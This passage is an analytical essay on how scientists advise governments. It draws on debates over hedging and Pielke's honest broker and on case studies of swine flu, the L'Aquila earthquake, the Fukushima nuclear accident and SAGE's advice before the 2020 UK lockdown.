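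Another philosopher, Gregor Betz, recommends more thorough hedging. Advisers can give ranges, state their assumptions or say only that something is possible, and keep weakening a claim until no reasonable person would doubt it. "Closing schools will cut infections by 30 per cent" might become "if children spread this virus as they spread flu, closing schools will cut infections by 10 to 50 per cent". A minister will then ask how likely it is that children spread it like flu. The adviser must either make that uncertain judgement or widen the range until it is useless.

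Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, find Betz's defence of value-free science unconvincing for this sort of reason, though they still see political grounds for hedging in public. Betz's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has detailed rules for expressing uncertainty. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC has to translate its findings for its readers. Pielke goes further and accuses the IPCC of stealth advocacy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*

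*Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that hedging can still keep advice free of such value judgements when the choice of method adds little uncertainty of its own and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. Emergencies rarely meet either condition. For example, the foot-and-mouth modellers had to decide how alike neighbouring farms were, and ministers dropped Southwood's caveat within weeks. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, suggests the more modest aim of minimising, rather than excluding, the influence of values when scientists accept or reject claims. That is probably the right aim for advisers, because a minister who gets a range and its assumptions has more of the decision left to make than one who hears only that the evidence is sufficient.

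### Objections to the honest broker

Pielke defines the honest broker by the wish to clarify, or sometimes expand, a government's options, and compares the role to a travel website such as Expedia. He does not ask the broker to list every option, which would be impossible because a government could, for example, close schools by age, region or day of the week in countless combinations. He also thinks a government can do without a broker when competing advocates together already cover the range of options.

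But if the list is incomplete, somebody has to decide what goes on it, and *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement* notes that selecting options in advance inevitably involves value judgements. An adviser might leave out paying parents to keep their children at home because the treasury would object to the cost, and the minister would then never know it had been an option. Ordering the list also requires a choice, just as a travel website has to decide which flight to show first.

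Pielke agrees that one person cannot do the honest broker's job alone, because every individual has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. He wants authoritative committees with good connections to policy-makers to do it instead. In *Improve how science advice is provided to governments*, Pielke draws on a project that compared pandemic advice in almost 20 countries. He recommends that advisory panels include a variety of disciplines and political views, depending on the panel's role, and that advisers have clear terms of reference.

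A mixed committee should notice more omissions than one person would. Politics still affects the list, though, because someone in government usually picks the members. A committee is also slow, so a prime minister who needs an answer the same night will call the chief scientific adviser instead.

Jasanoff reviewed the book for American Scientist (2008) and thought its account of politics too simple. She objected that new knowledge keeps turning questions of value into questions that facts constrain. School closure could become such a question, because most of the disagreement about lost lessons would disappear if researchers found that a disease killed one in ten infected children.

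She also argued that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the options. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing regulated research on human embryos up to 14 days old. Many people think this compromise calmed a dispute that a longer list of options would have prolonged. Pielke could reply that the committee was advocating openly, since the government had asked it for recommendations. But he also warns that authoritative bodies lose legitimacy when they advocate, and Warnock's committee seems to have gained legitimacy.

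Jasanoff would prefer experts to be honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives, who disclose the limits of what they know. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), discusses a different ideal, the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving particular interests and values but tries to help people solve a problem together instead of narrowing their choices. This is more candid than claiming neutrality, but a new government might not want to keep a partisan chief scientific adviser appointed by its predecessor.

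### Credible, relevant and legitimate

An adviser can choose a suitable role and still have no effect. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) argues that science is more likely to influence action when it is credible, relevant ("salient" in the paper) and legitimate at the same time. Credible advice rests on sound evidence and argument. Relevant advice answers a question the decision-maker has, in time to be useful. Advice is legitimate when the people it affects think the advisers worked fairly and took their interests and values into account.

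*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, by Cash, Clark and colleagues, supports the framework with case studies, including water management in the United States, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. It found that people on different sides of a boundary, such as scientists and officials, value the three qualities differently, and that trying to increase one can reduce another. None of these cases was a sudden national emergency, when there is less time to repair lost trust.

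Speed and credibility conflict most often. An academy that spends a year checking its report may deliver it after the decision has been made. Advice can also gain legitimacy with one group and lose it with another, as when MAFF's closeness to farmers made its advice more acceptable to them but less acceptable to people who ate beef.

The foot-and-mouth modellers gave relevant advice that Tony Blair found credible but many vets disputed. Giving local vets a larger role might have made the advice more legitimate and more accurate, but also slower.

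## Swine flu, the L'Aquila earthquake and Fukushima, 2009 to 2011

The modellers who advised Tony Blair on foot-and-mouth disease could use the ministry's records of infected farms. When a new influenza virus, H1N1 or swine flu, appeared in Mexico in April 2009, British ministers wanted the same help before anyone had comparable data. They heard on 27 April that modellers could not yet do much, but they kept asking for forecasts. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the UK's response, remarks that modellers are not "court astrologers".

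Their main difficulty was that nobody knew how many people had caught the virus, because many had symptoms too mild to see a doctor about. If 10 out of 1,000 known patients die, a virus seems to kill 1 per cent of the people it infects. If another 19,000 people were infected but never saw a doctor, the true figure is 0.05 per cent. Hine recommended looking into early blood surveys, which can detect infection in people who never felt ill.

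### Planning scenarios and death counts

The UK planned for a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. Hospitals and undertakers use such a scenario to prepare, but it is not a forecast. In the version of 16 July 2009, 30 per cent of the population would fall ill and 0.35 per cent of those people would die, which comes to roughly 65,000 deaths in a country of about 61 million. The government lowered the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October.

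Several people told Hine that they were uneasy about this method. The word "reasonable" made the resulting scenario sound more likely than it was. Each assumption was pessimistic but possible, but a scenario that combines several of them is much less likely than any one alone. If a virus has a 1 in 10 chance of spreading so widely and an independent 1 in 10 chance of being so deadly, the chance of both is 1 in 100.

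In June, President Obama asked PCAST to assess US preparations. PCAST's *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza* (2009) described a "plausible scenario" for the autumn and winter. The table compares both scenarios with what happened. The American outcomes are the CDC's later estimates for the year from April 2009, and the British outcome is the number of known deaths by 18 March 2010.

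| | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People ill, US | 60–120 million | About 61 million |
| Hospital admissions, US | Up to 1.8 million | About 274,000 |
| Deaths, US | 30,000–90,000 | About 12,500 |
| Deaths, UK | Up to 65,000 | 457 |

PCAST came close on how many people would fall ill but greatly overestimated the severity of the illness. It also warned that infections could peak in mid-October, just as the first large supplies of vaccine arrived. Infections peaked in late October, when vaccine was still scarce, so the scenario was useful even though its death toll was wrong.

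PCAST had stressed that this was "a planning scenario, not a prediction". The trade magazine EHS Today still ran the headline *President's Advisors Predict as many as 90,000 H1N1 Flu Deaths*, though the article said that people "could" die. A White House blog post about the report, *Diligence on H1N1* (2009), also used the word "predictions". The Washington Post kept the word "could", according to KFF Health News' *Report Warns H1N1 Could Affect Half Of U.S. Population*.

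The advisers themselves had added to the confusion. In a passage quoted by the Deccan Herald, they narrated the scenario in the future tense, writing that between 30,000 and 90,000 people "will have died", and the disclaimer came afterwards. PCAST also recommended that the government publish several planning scenarios, but its summary gave figures for only one. CIDRAP News' *CDC offers perspective on White House flu severity scenario* (2009) noted that these figures drew most public attention, although health officials had already said that the virus seemed about as severe as seasonal flu.

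England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, was careful to explain that 65,000 deaths was a figure for planners. Hine found that some journalists reported this responsibly, but that people still thought the government was predicting that many. By the second wave, SAGE's modellers had enough data to make very accurate forecasts, but the government never used them in public because it was still talking about its planning assumptions. Hine wanted SAGE to publish its forecasts regularly, so that no single number would be news and people could see the estimates change.

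The British response cost £1.2 billion (Williams, 2010), and Hine judged it proportionate. But planning for the worst had limited the government's options. The vaccine manufacturer Baxter agreed to a break clause in its contract with the government, but another manufacturer, GSK, refused. Hine recommended that ministers decide early in a pandemic whether to prepare for the worst case or the most likely one, and change course as they learned more. Without such a decision, officials tend to plan and spend for the worst case.

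### One scientific statement for ministers

British guidance already made the GCSA responsible for settling scientific disagreements before advice reached ministers, but in 2009 this did not always happen. The GCSA, John Beddington, would tell the ministerial crisis committee what SAGE thought, and ministers would then ask Donaldson for a public health view. Several people told Hine that SAGE relied too heavily on modellers and heard too little from those who dealt with patients and outbreaks. Ministers ended up reconciling the two sides in their own meetings. Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish ministers also wanted to know that their own medical officers had examined the advice.

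Hine therefore recommended a process that would give all these ministers a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". She reasoned that ministers are poorly placed to judge a technical dispute, and that they should use their crisis meetings to decide what to do. But the dispute could have been useful to them. If the people treating patients thought the virus was milder than the modellers feared, that was a reason to hesitate before spending money to prepare for the worst case.

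Hine's review accepts that ministers sometimes need to hear a range of views. It recommends briefing respected scientists outside SAGE so that they can challenge the official advice, partly to guard against groupthink, in which a close-knit group fails to question its shared assumptions. A unified statement can serve ministers well if it explains what the advisers disagreed about and why. SAGE still aimed for a single consensus view in 2020, and *Science advice in a crisis* (Sasse, Haddon and Nice, 2020) reports that scientists again complained that year that modellers had too much weight in it.

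### The L'Aquila earthquake

In L'Aquila, Italy, an official gave the public a simpler and more comforting message than the experts' conclusions. Small tremors had shaken the city for months, and a local technician was alarming residents with predictions of a large earthquake. On 31 March 2009 the civil protection department brought a group of experts there, largely to calm people. Before they met, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists do not accept that such tremors are a good sign. The experts concluded that a strong earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule it out. A strong earthquake struck on 6 April and killed 309 people, some of whom had stayed indoors when they would normally have slept outside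 after a tremor.

In October 2012 a court sentenced De Bernardinis and six scientists to six years in prison for manslaughter. The judge convicted them of assessing the risk superficially and giving false reassurance, though many scientists abroad thought they were being punished for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. It held that their assessment was consistent with the science of the time and that De Bernardinis alone was to blame for the reassurance. It cut his sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. The courts thus separated the scientists' duty to assess a risk from the official's duty to describe it accurately. They did not require the scientists to correct him, though doing so would have helped the city.

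### An assurance about explosions

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could no longer cool the reactors, and the fuel in three of them melted. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, had two official sources of advice. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated nuclear plants but belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission was a small group of experts who also checked NISA's work.

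The Cabinet Secretariat of Japan's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter from the government's inquiry, describes how little help Kan got on the first evening. NISA's head could not tell him where the plant's emergency generators were. Other officials could not give definite answers about a possible meltdown, and had not brought the laws they wanted him to apply. TEPCO's executives knew little more, and had to call the plant on their mobile phones. Kan declared an emergency at 19:03, more than two hours after TEPCO had told NISA that the legal conditions for one had been met.

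Kan took Haruki Madarame, the nuclear engineer who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, on a helicopter flight to the plant early the next morning. On the way, Kan asked what would happen if the reactor core was no longer under water, and Madarame said it would produce hydrogen. Kan asked whether the hydrogen would explode. Madarame said no, because the containment vessel around the reactor was full of nitrogen and had no oxygen.

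At 15:36 that afternoon, hydrogen blew apart the building around the first reactor. It had leaked from the containment vessel into the building, which was full of ordinary air. Kan's advisers and ministers learned of the explosion from television. In a Nikkei newspaper interview translated by the blog EX-SKF (2014), Madarame insists that his answer was correct and that Kan's mistake was to feel reassured by it. This is a poor defence, because Kan needed to know whether there could be an explosion at the plant, and that depended on whether the containment vessel leaked. Ministers had dropped Southwood's caveat about BSE, but in this case Madarame himself left out the most important condition.

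The two men also misunderstood each other about seawater, which TEPCO wanted to pump into the reactor to cool it. Kan asked whether this might restart the nuclear chain reaction, and Madarame replied that the possibility was "not zero". He later said he had meant the possibility was negligible, but the politicians took his answer as a warning. EX-SKF's *Nikkei Shinbun's Interview of Haruki Madarame (4/7)* (2014) adds that the politicians thought a restarted chain reaction meant a nuclear explosion. TEPCO's representative in Kan's office told the plant to stop pumping until the prime minister approved. The plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, pretended to obey but kept pumping.

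On 13 March the government's chief spokesman warned that a second explosion was possible, but said it would not harm the reactor or its containment vessel (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2011). The explosion came the next day. It injured workers and wrecked hoses and fire engines they needed to cool another reactor, none of which the spokesman's assurance had covered. By then Kan had lost confidence in his official advisers, and during March he appointed several academics as special advisers to the cabinet.

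### The forecasts that did not reach Kan

The Japanese government had a computer system called SPEEDI for forecasting where the wind would carry radioactive material after an accident. Its forecasts required data on how much the reactors were releasing, but the loss of power had disabled the equipment that measured this. The system's operators instead entered an assumed release of one unit an hour. The results could show which way the material would go, but not how large a dose people would receive.

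Officials sent the forecasts to several ministries and agencies, but nobody told Kan about them. *The Prometheus Trap / 5 days in the Prime Minister's Office*, an article from an investigation by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, reports that US forces in Japan were receiving SPEEDI data before Kan knew that the system existed. Many evacuees assumed that they would be safer the farther they went. Thousands of people from the coastal town of Namie moved inland to the north-west, where wind and rain brought some of the heaviest contamination on 15 March. The government did not publish a SPEEDI map until 23 March.

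The two main official inquiries disagreed about how much the forecasts would have helped. The government's inquiry thought they could have shown people when to leave and in which direction. The inquiry set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, thought they were too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones without data on the release. They could both be right, since people may be able to use a forecast to avoid going north-west even if it is useless for setting a boundary. But the wind kept changing, and nobody knew when the largest release would come. In 2014 Japan's new nuclear regulator decided to base evacuations on measured radiation rather than forecasts.

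### The radiation limit for schools

One of Kan's new advisers was Toshiso Kosako, an expert on radiation safety at the University of Tokyo. He resigned over a decision that the education ministry announced on 19 April, to let Fukushima's children use school playgrounds where radiation was below 3.8 microsieverts an hour. The ministry had worked backwards from a yearly dose of 20 millisieverts. It assumed that a child spends 8 hours a day outdoors and 16 hours in a wooden house, which lets in 40 per cent of the radiation:

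3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 millisieverts, a year

The normal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, but international guidelines allow a government to choose a level between 1 and 20 for people living in an area contaminated by an accident. The Nuclear Safety Commission approved the ministry's plan within hours and without a formal meeting. On 29 April Kosako announced his resignation in tears. He said he could not accept such a dose for young children, as a scholar or as a human being.

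Radiation experts usually assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose. On that assumption, a year at 20 millisieverts adds about 0.1 percentage points to an average person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer, and perhaps two or three times as much for a small child. No calculation can show whether parents should accept this risk to keep a school open. Kosako was therefore openly giving what Birch would call normatively heavy advice. His resignation probably had more effect than his private advice. On 27 May, after his resignation and protests by parents, the ministry adopted a target of 1 millisievert a year for children's exposure at school and offered to pay for removing contaminated soil.

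### Twenty kilometres or eighty

By the evening of 12 March, Japan had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. A day later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised Americans to stay at least 50 miles (about 80 kilometres) away. Many people in Japan took the larger distance as a sign that their government was hiding something.

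The advice differed partly because the Americans had little data from the plant and so assumed very severe damage in their calculations. The commission's chairman also believed that a pool of used fuel had boiled dry, which later proved wrong. But the two governments would have had reason to advise differently even if they had agreed on every fact. About two million people lived within 80 kilometres of the plant, and only a few of them were American. Evacuation also harms people, and dozens of patients from one hospital near the plant died while being evacuated or soon afterwards. In terms of the school-closure calculation, the harm of acting needlessly was far greater for Japan, so it had reason to demand stronger evidence before acting.

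Neither circle matched the area that was contaminated. Most of the village of Iitate was more than 30 kilometres north-west of the plant, but contamination there was so high that in April the government told residents to leave. Many places closer to the plant had much less contamination.

### The risk to Tokyo

France advised its citizens in Tokyo, more than 200 kilometres from the plant, to leave. The British government asked SAGE whether it should do the same. Beddington explained SAGE's reasoning to the British embassy by telephone on 15 March. He began with a reasonable worst case in which cooling failed, a core melted, and an explosion threw radioactive material about 500 metres into the air. He then added the worst weather, with wind blowing towards Tokyo and rain bringing the material down on the city. Even so, he said, the serious danger would stay within about 30 kilometres of the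 plant. For comparison, the fire at Chernobyl in 1986 sent material up to about 30,000 feet (9,000 metres), and the Soviet authorities set an exclusion zone of roughly 30 kilometres.

SAGE concluded that people did not need to leave Tokyo because of radiation. The embassy stayed open and published transcripts of Beddington's briefings, which let anyone check his assumptions. The Foreign Office nevertheless advised British citizens in Tokyo to consider leaving, partly because supplies and transport might fail. SAGE had not assessed those risks, so the Foreign Office was not rejecting its advice.

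At Kan's request, Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, prepared a much more pessimistic scenario, in which workers had to abandon the plant and the pools of used fuel failed too. On 25 March he reported that people up to 170 kilometres away might have to move, and that those up to 250 kilometres away, including people in Tokyo, might need the option of leaving. The government kept the report secret for months.

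Events supported Beddington's advice, but they do not prove that he chose the right "reasonable" worst case. According to the Cabinet Secretariat of Japan, Yoshida considered sending away everyone except the staff needed to control the reactors on the night of 14 March. Kan's ministers understood that TEPCO wanted to withdraw everybody, and Kan feared that a full withdrawal would also mean losing control of a second nuclear plant nearby. Beddington's first scenario did not include that chain of failures. He was also considering only whether radiation would soon endanger people in Tokyo, while Kondo was also considering where people could live in the following years.

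### Regulatory capture and reform

The Diet's inquiry was the first independent commission it had ever set up, as the commission's report notes (NAIIC, 2012). Its chairman was Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of Japan's Science Council. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed regulatory capture, in which dependence, interest or a shared outlook leads a regulator or adviser to serve the industry it oversees.

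The best evidence of the industry's influence on its regulators dates from the early 1990s, when a working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should be able to survive a long loss of power. Under the official guidelines, they did not have to. The working group asked the power companies to draft the reasons for leaving the guidelines alone, so the regulators relied on advice that the industry had written. The guidelines were still in force when the tsunami struck.

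The commission also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. NISA did not order TEPCO to act. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, well above the 10-metre ground under the main reactor buildings. The company did not give NISA this result until four days before the disaster.

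The companies could capture NISA without bribery because its officials often moved between regulating nuclear power and promoting it, and knew less about the plants than the companies did. The companies feared that new safety rules would force them to close reactors and help opponents who were suing them. Regulators feared that a new rule might imply that the plants they had already approved were unsafe. The commission also had evidence that NISA learned of measures American plants adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to cope with a sudden loss of power, but did not pass them on to the Japanese companies. This fits the account less well, because secrecy and lack of interest could explain it as easily as capture.

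In his preface to the English version, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that this excused the individuals who had made the decisions. The cultural explanation was also unnecessary, because the arrangements the commission described would weaken a regulator in any country.

In September 2012 Japan abolished both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new body is outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to jobs promoting nuclear power. It holds most of its meetings in public. Companies had provided protection against severe accidents voluntarily, but it now became compulsory, and old reactors had to meet the new standards before they could restart.

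Most of the authority's first staff came from NISA and had worked under the old system, but the authority has still been willing to refuse the industry. In November 2024 it rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. During the review, the authority found that the operator had rewritten some of its geological data.

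## How SAGE advised before the first UK lockdown, January to March 2020

Deirdre Hine's review of the swine flu response had recommended a unified statement of scientific advice. Ten years later, SAGE had to produce one about a new coronavirus from Wuhan, China. SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. By the time the government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, about two million people in England had probably caught it.

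### How a question became advice

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired SAGE. According to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on government decision-making (Hallett, 2025), most requests for SAGE's advice in the early months came from the officials who ran COBR's secretariat. Modellers in SPI-M-O studied how the epidemic might develop, and behavioural scientists in SPI-B studied how the public might respond. SAGE also sent questions to NERVTAG, the health department's standing committee on new respiratory viruses.

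The modellers often started work without a commission. Teams from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and other universities ran separate models, compared their results at SPI-M-O's meetings and agreed on a consensus statement for SAGE. SAGE discussed the statement alongside other evidence, and its secretariat wrote minutes for the two chairs to approve. These minutes served as SAGE's own consensus statement and left out minority opinions. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed the advice by two days at most.

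Vallance and Whitty took the advice to Prime Minister Boris Johnson and other ministers at COBR and in Downing Street briefings. They did not tell SAGE what ministers had said in private. This protected the scientists from political pressure but made it harder for them to learn what the government wanted to achieve. Lucy Yardley, who became co-chair of SPI-B in April, told the Inquiry that its members mostly had to guess which decisions their advice had affected. Vallance also thought some of the questions the scientists received were too detailed for the available evidence, while SPI-B's first chair found some of the early ones vague.

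### From a "very low" risk to lockdown

On 13 January NERVTAG considered the risk to the UK population "very low". The minutes of SAGE's first meeting, nine days later, recorded that it might not need to meet again. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021) uses these and later documents to trace how the advice changed.

On 25 February SAGE noted evidence from Wuhan, Hong Kong and Singapore that closing schools, isolating households and keeping people apart could reduce R to about 1. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, so an epidemic stops growing when R falls to 1. Freedman (2020), in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid‐19*, points out that this was almost a month before the lockdown.

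Two days later SAGE discussed a reasonable worst-case scenario in which 80 per cent of the population caught the virus and 1 per cent of those infected died, about 520,000 people. Hospitals would probably run out of beds well before the peak. The paper for that meeting described the choice between starting with strict measures and adding measures gradually as "a political decision". Birch calls this a mixed judgement, because it depends both on values and on which approach would prevent more infections.

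SAGE soon chose between the possible measures itself. On 5 March it advised that the science supported isolating people with symptoms together with their households, and isolating older and vulnerable people about two weeks later. It did not recommend closing schools or asking everyone to keep apart. A paper dated 9 March went further, saying that using only a subset of the possible measures "would be ideal". A gradual approach would let scientists observe the effect of each step, but Freedman thinks SAGE relied more on doubts about how long the public would obey strict rules.

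SAGE also feared that stopping the virus in the spring would only postpone the epidemic. It estimated that R would be 2.4 in a population with no immunity. On the simplest model, an epidemic with that R starts to shrink once 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58 per cent, of people are immune. If the government lifted strict measures after they had prevented most infections, the virus could return in the autumn, just before the busiest time of year for hospitals. A slower epidemic in spring and summer would spread out the demand for beds and leave enough people immune to prevent a second wave. Vallance denied that this was a "herd immunity strategy". Birch understands why he disliked the term, but notes that the plan relied on widespread infection to produce herd immunity.

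The plan also relied on having enough time. On 2 March SPI-M-O reported that the virus was very probably already spreading within the UK. Few people could get a test, so nobody knew how many had caught it. Travellers had brought infections back from half-term holidays in Italy and Spain, and Freedman writes that the resulting surge took time to appear in the data.

In early March, SAGE assumed for planning purposes that infections were doubling every four to six days. A modeller later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the true figure in mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days. Birch cites estimates that imply even faster growth, with total infections in England reaching 20,000 to 28,000 by 2 March and 1.9 to 2.3 million by 23 March. That is roughly a ninetyfold increase in three weeks, or a doubling about every three and a quarter days. If infections had doubled every five days, they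 would have increased only eighteenfold.

### What changed in mid-March

By 13 March it was clear there were several times as many cases as scientists had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Three days later SAGE discussed the Imperial paper in which Neil Ferguson's team argued for suppression. The team projected that, in a reasonable worst case, patients would need at least eight times as many critical care beds as the country had, even with measures milder than suppression.

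SPI-M-O agreed that the government should introduce general social distancing and close schools as soon as practical. SAGE was more cautious on 16 March and advised additional distancing without specifying all the measures. On 18 March it supported closing schools. The government asked the public to keep apart on 16 March, closed schools on 20 March and made the lockdown compulsory on 23 March.

Freedman attributes the change mainly to better data, which showed that Britain was further into the epidemic than SAGE had thought. Birch is not convinced that the shortage of beds was enough to change SAGE's mind, because SAGE had known since February that hospitals might run out. He thinks the Imperial paper mattered because it introduced a new option. The government would close schools again whenever cases rose sharply, until a vaccine arrived. The paper projected that schools would be closed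 about two-thirds of the time for at least 18 months. Birch found no sign in official documents from before 16 March that SAGE had considered this option realistic.

John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told Hallett's Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdown in detail, which supports Birch. He said the group spent less time on such radical measures in early March than it should have, because it was not clear to him that they were "politically acceptable". New data can explain why the advice suddenly became urgent, but the modellers did not need a count of British cases to start working out the effects of a long lockdown.

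### The charge of groupthink

In October 2021 the House of Commons health and science committees published a joint report on the pandemic. They saw a degree of groupthink in the agreement between ministers and their official advisers, and thought it had made Britain less open to other countries' methods.

The way SAGE recruited its experts partly supports the charge. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list with the secretariat and included people who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola. They had no systematic way of ensuring variety in the group, and Vallance later admitted a tendency to choose people who were already "known". Leon Danon, a Bristol modeller who joined SPI-M-O in February, said that modellers from Imperial and the London School dominated it, and that the advice was less robust as a result. Medley said SPI-M-O and SPI-B had no links at first, although the modellers'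 results depended on how people would behave.

SAGE had also adapted its worst-case scenario from one for pandemic influenza. According to its minutes of 18 February, contact tracing would no longer be useful once the virus was spreading within the UK. A group with more experience of controlling other diseases might have questioned that view sooner.

Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, complained that SAGE and its subgroups put too much emphasis on consensus. He thought a single view gave ministers too few options, and that officials and ministers did not always hear the minority view. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he did not attend any SAGE meetings, so he could not put his own view to the group in person.

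SAGE's defenders replied that its members did disagree, even if the minutes did not show it. Angela McLean, who became the GCSA in 2023, distinguished a consensus from a compromise. Whitty said that SAGE gave the central scientific view and, where necessary, the range of opinion around it. He and Vallance tried to explain that range to Johnson in person, and officials from several departments could listen to the debates. But a minister who read only the minutes would have missed the disagreement, and Hallett was not sure that the officials felt able to challenge the minutes.

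Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, argued for consensus on the grounds that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to believe, and would then depend on one person's judgement. Whitty warned that inviting "every possible representative group" would have made SAGE impossibly large and left its members less time to challenge one another. He was probably right about the size, but SAGE could have included a wider range of experts without adding seats.

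SAGE also changed its advice within two weeks. Freedman compares SAGE with the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed Iraq's weapons for the British government before the 2003 war. That committee kept believing that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons even when inspectors found little evidence of them. SAGE was much more willing to respond to new evidence.

Groupthink is therefore a fair criticism of SAGE's planning assumptions but less so of its discussions. It also does not fully explain Edmunds's account, in which uncertainty about what ministers would accept held the modelling back. He did not mention pressure from colleagues. A more varied group might have questioned the assumptions about influenza, but only ministers could have told the modellers that a lockdown was worth considering.

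### Three explanations of the failure

*The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, by the political scientist Cairney, compares SAGE's minutes and papers with the government's decisions and finds that they matched closely in the weeks before lockdown. When ministers said they were "guided by the science", they meant their own scientists. Cairney explains the match with research on how interest groups gain access to government. Groups that want to keep access learn to accept the government's definition of a problem, make modest demands and keep disagreements private. Scientists outside government who wanted to eliminate the virus could criticise the policy freely but had little influence on it.

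Cairney's evidence counts strongly against the claim that ministers ignored SAGE before the lockdown. It is weaker evidence that SAGE led them, because advisers and ministers may have started with similar views. The best evidence of SAGE's influence comes from the days after 16 March, when the government adopted measures that SAGE had not recommended two weeks earlier. If Cairney is right about what advisers must give up for access, Edmunds's caution was fairly normal.

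Freedman, a historian of war who sat on the official inquiry into the Iraq War, puts more of the responsibility on ministers. He thinks advice is dangerous when it is wrong and welcome, because nobody has a reason to challenge it. In July 2002 the British government, assuming that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, asked the Joint Intelligence Committee how Iraq might use them in a war. In early March 2020 SAGE's gradual approach suited ministers who feared the economic cost of stricter measures and wanted more time.

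Ministers could have asked better questions without understanding epidemiology. They could see that the public was becoming frightened and that other European governments were imposing restrictions. On 13 March SPI-B warned that some people would lose trust if Britain did not adopt measures they had seen abroad, and that the government would need to explain such a decision well. SAGE also wrongly assumed that other authorities were protecting care homes, and closer questioning might have exposed the mistake.

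Freedman proposes that ministers and experts talk while the advice is still taking shape. This risks political interference, which critics suspected when they learned that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. The minutes later showed that he had attended four and played a minor role. Freedman thinks publication gives some protection, but SAGE's minutes did not come out until the end of May. Even so, closer contact would have solved the problem Edmunds described, because he could have asked whether ministers would consider a lockdown.

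According to Birch, the main mistake was in SAGE's planning assumptions. They show two ways in which planners who prepare for a reasonable worst case can still be unready for something milder, although planners often suppose that such preparation is enough.

| Assumption in February and March 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Infections would double every 4–6 days | They doubled about every 3–4 days |
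| Surveillance would reveal an epidemic 9–11 weeks before its peak | SPI-M-O reported probable sustained spread about three weeks before infections peaked |
| No vaccine would arrive in time | The UK approved one in December 2020 |
| Measures would last 13–17 weeks and then end | Governments imposed and lifted restrictions repeatedly until 2022 |
| Half of households at most would obey quarantine | Compliance with the first lockdown was high |

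The first two assumptions were too optimistic, so reality was worse than the worst case. The other three were too pessimistic, and they made suppression, the government's best option, look pointless. If no vaccine ever arrives and people will tolerate only one period of restrictions, suppressing the virus in spring only delays the deaths until autumn, but suppression can save many of those lives if a vaccine arrives within a year.

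Birch normally wants normatively light advice, so that voters can hold ministers responsible for the value judgements. He allows normatively heavy advice when three conditions hold: the advisers have good reason to think that one action is the best way to avert a disaster, a neutral list of options is unlikely to lead ministers to take that action, and the disaster is bad enough to outweigh the loss of democratic accountability.

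The mid-March advice met this test, but the advice of 5 March did not, because SAGE had left out options that could have prevented more deaths. Birch also wants advisers to describe the circumstances in which ministers would regret following a recommendation. On 5 March, SAGE could have warned that, if a vaccine arrived, its slower strategy might have led to tens of thousands of deaths that suppression would have prevented.

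One objection is that the second wave SAGE feared did arrive, and the official UK death toll rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 on 1 March 2021. Birch replies that even this wave did not produce herd immunity, since infections rose again in summer 2021 despite vaccination. An epidemic large enough to produce it in spring 2020 would probably have killed far more people. The reply is strong, but SAGE did not know in March 2020 how soon a vaccine would come. Birch's remedy has the advantage that advisers can use it even when ministers ask the wrong questions.

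### The Inquiry's verdict and the 23,000 deaths

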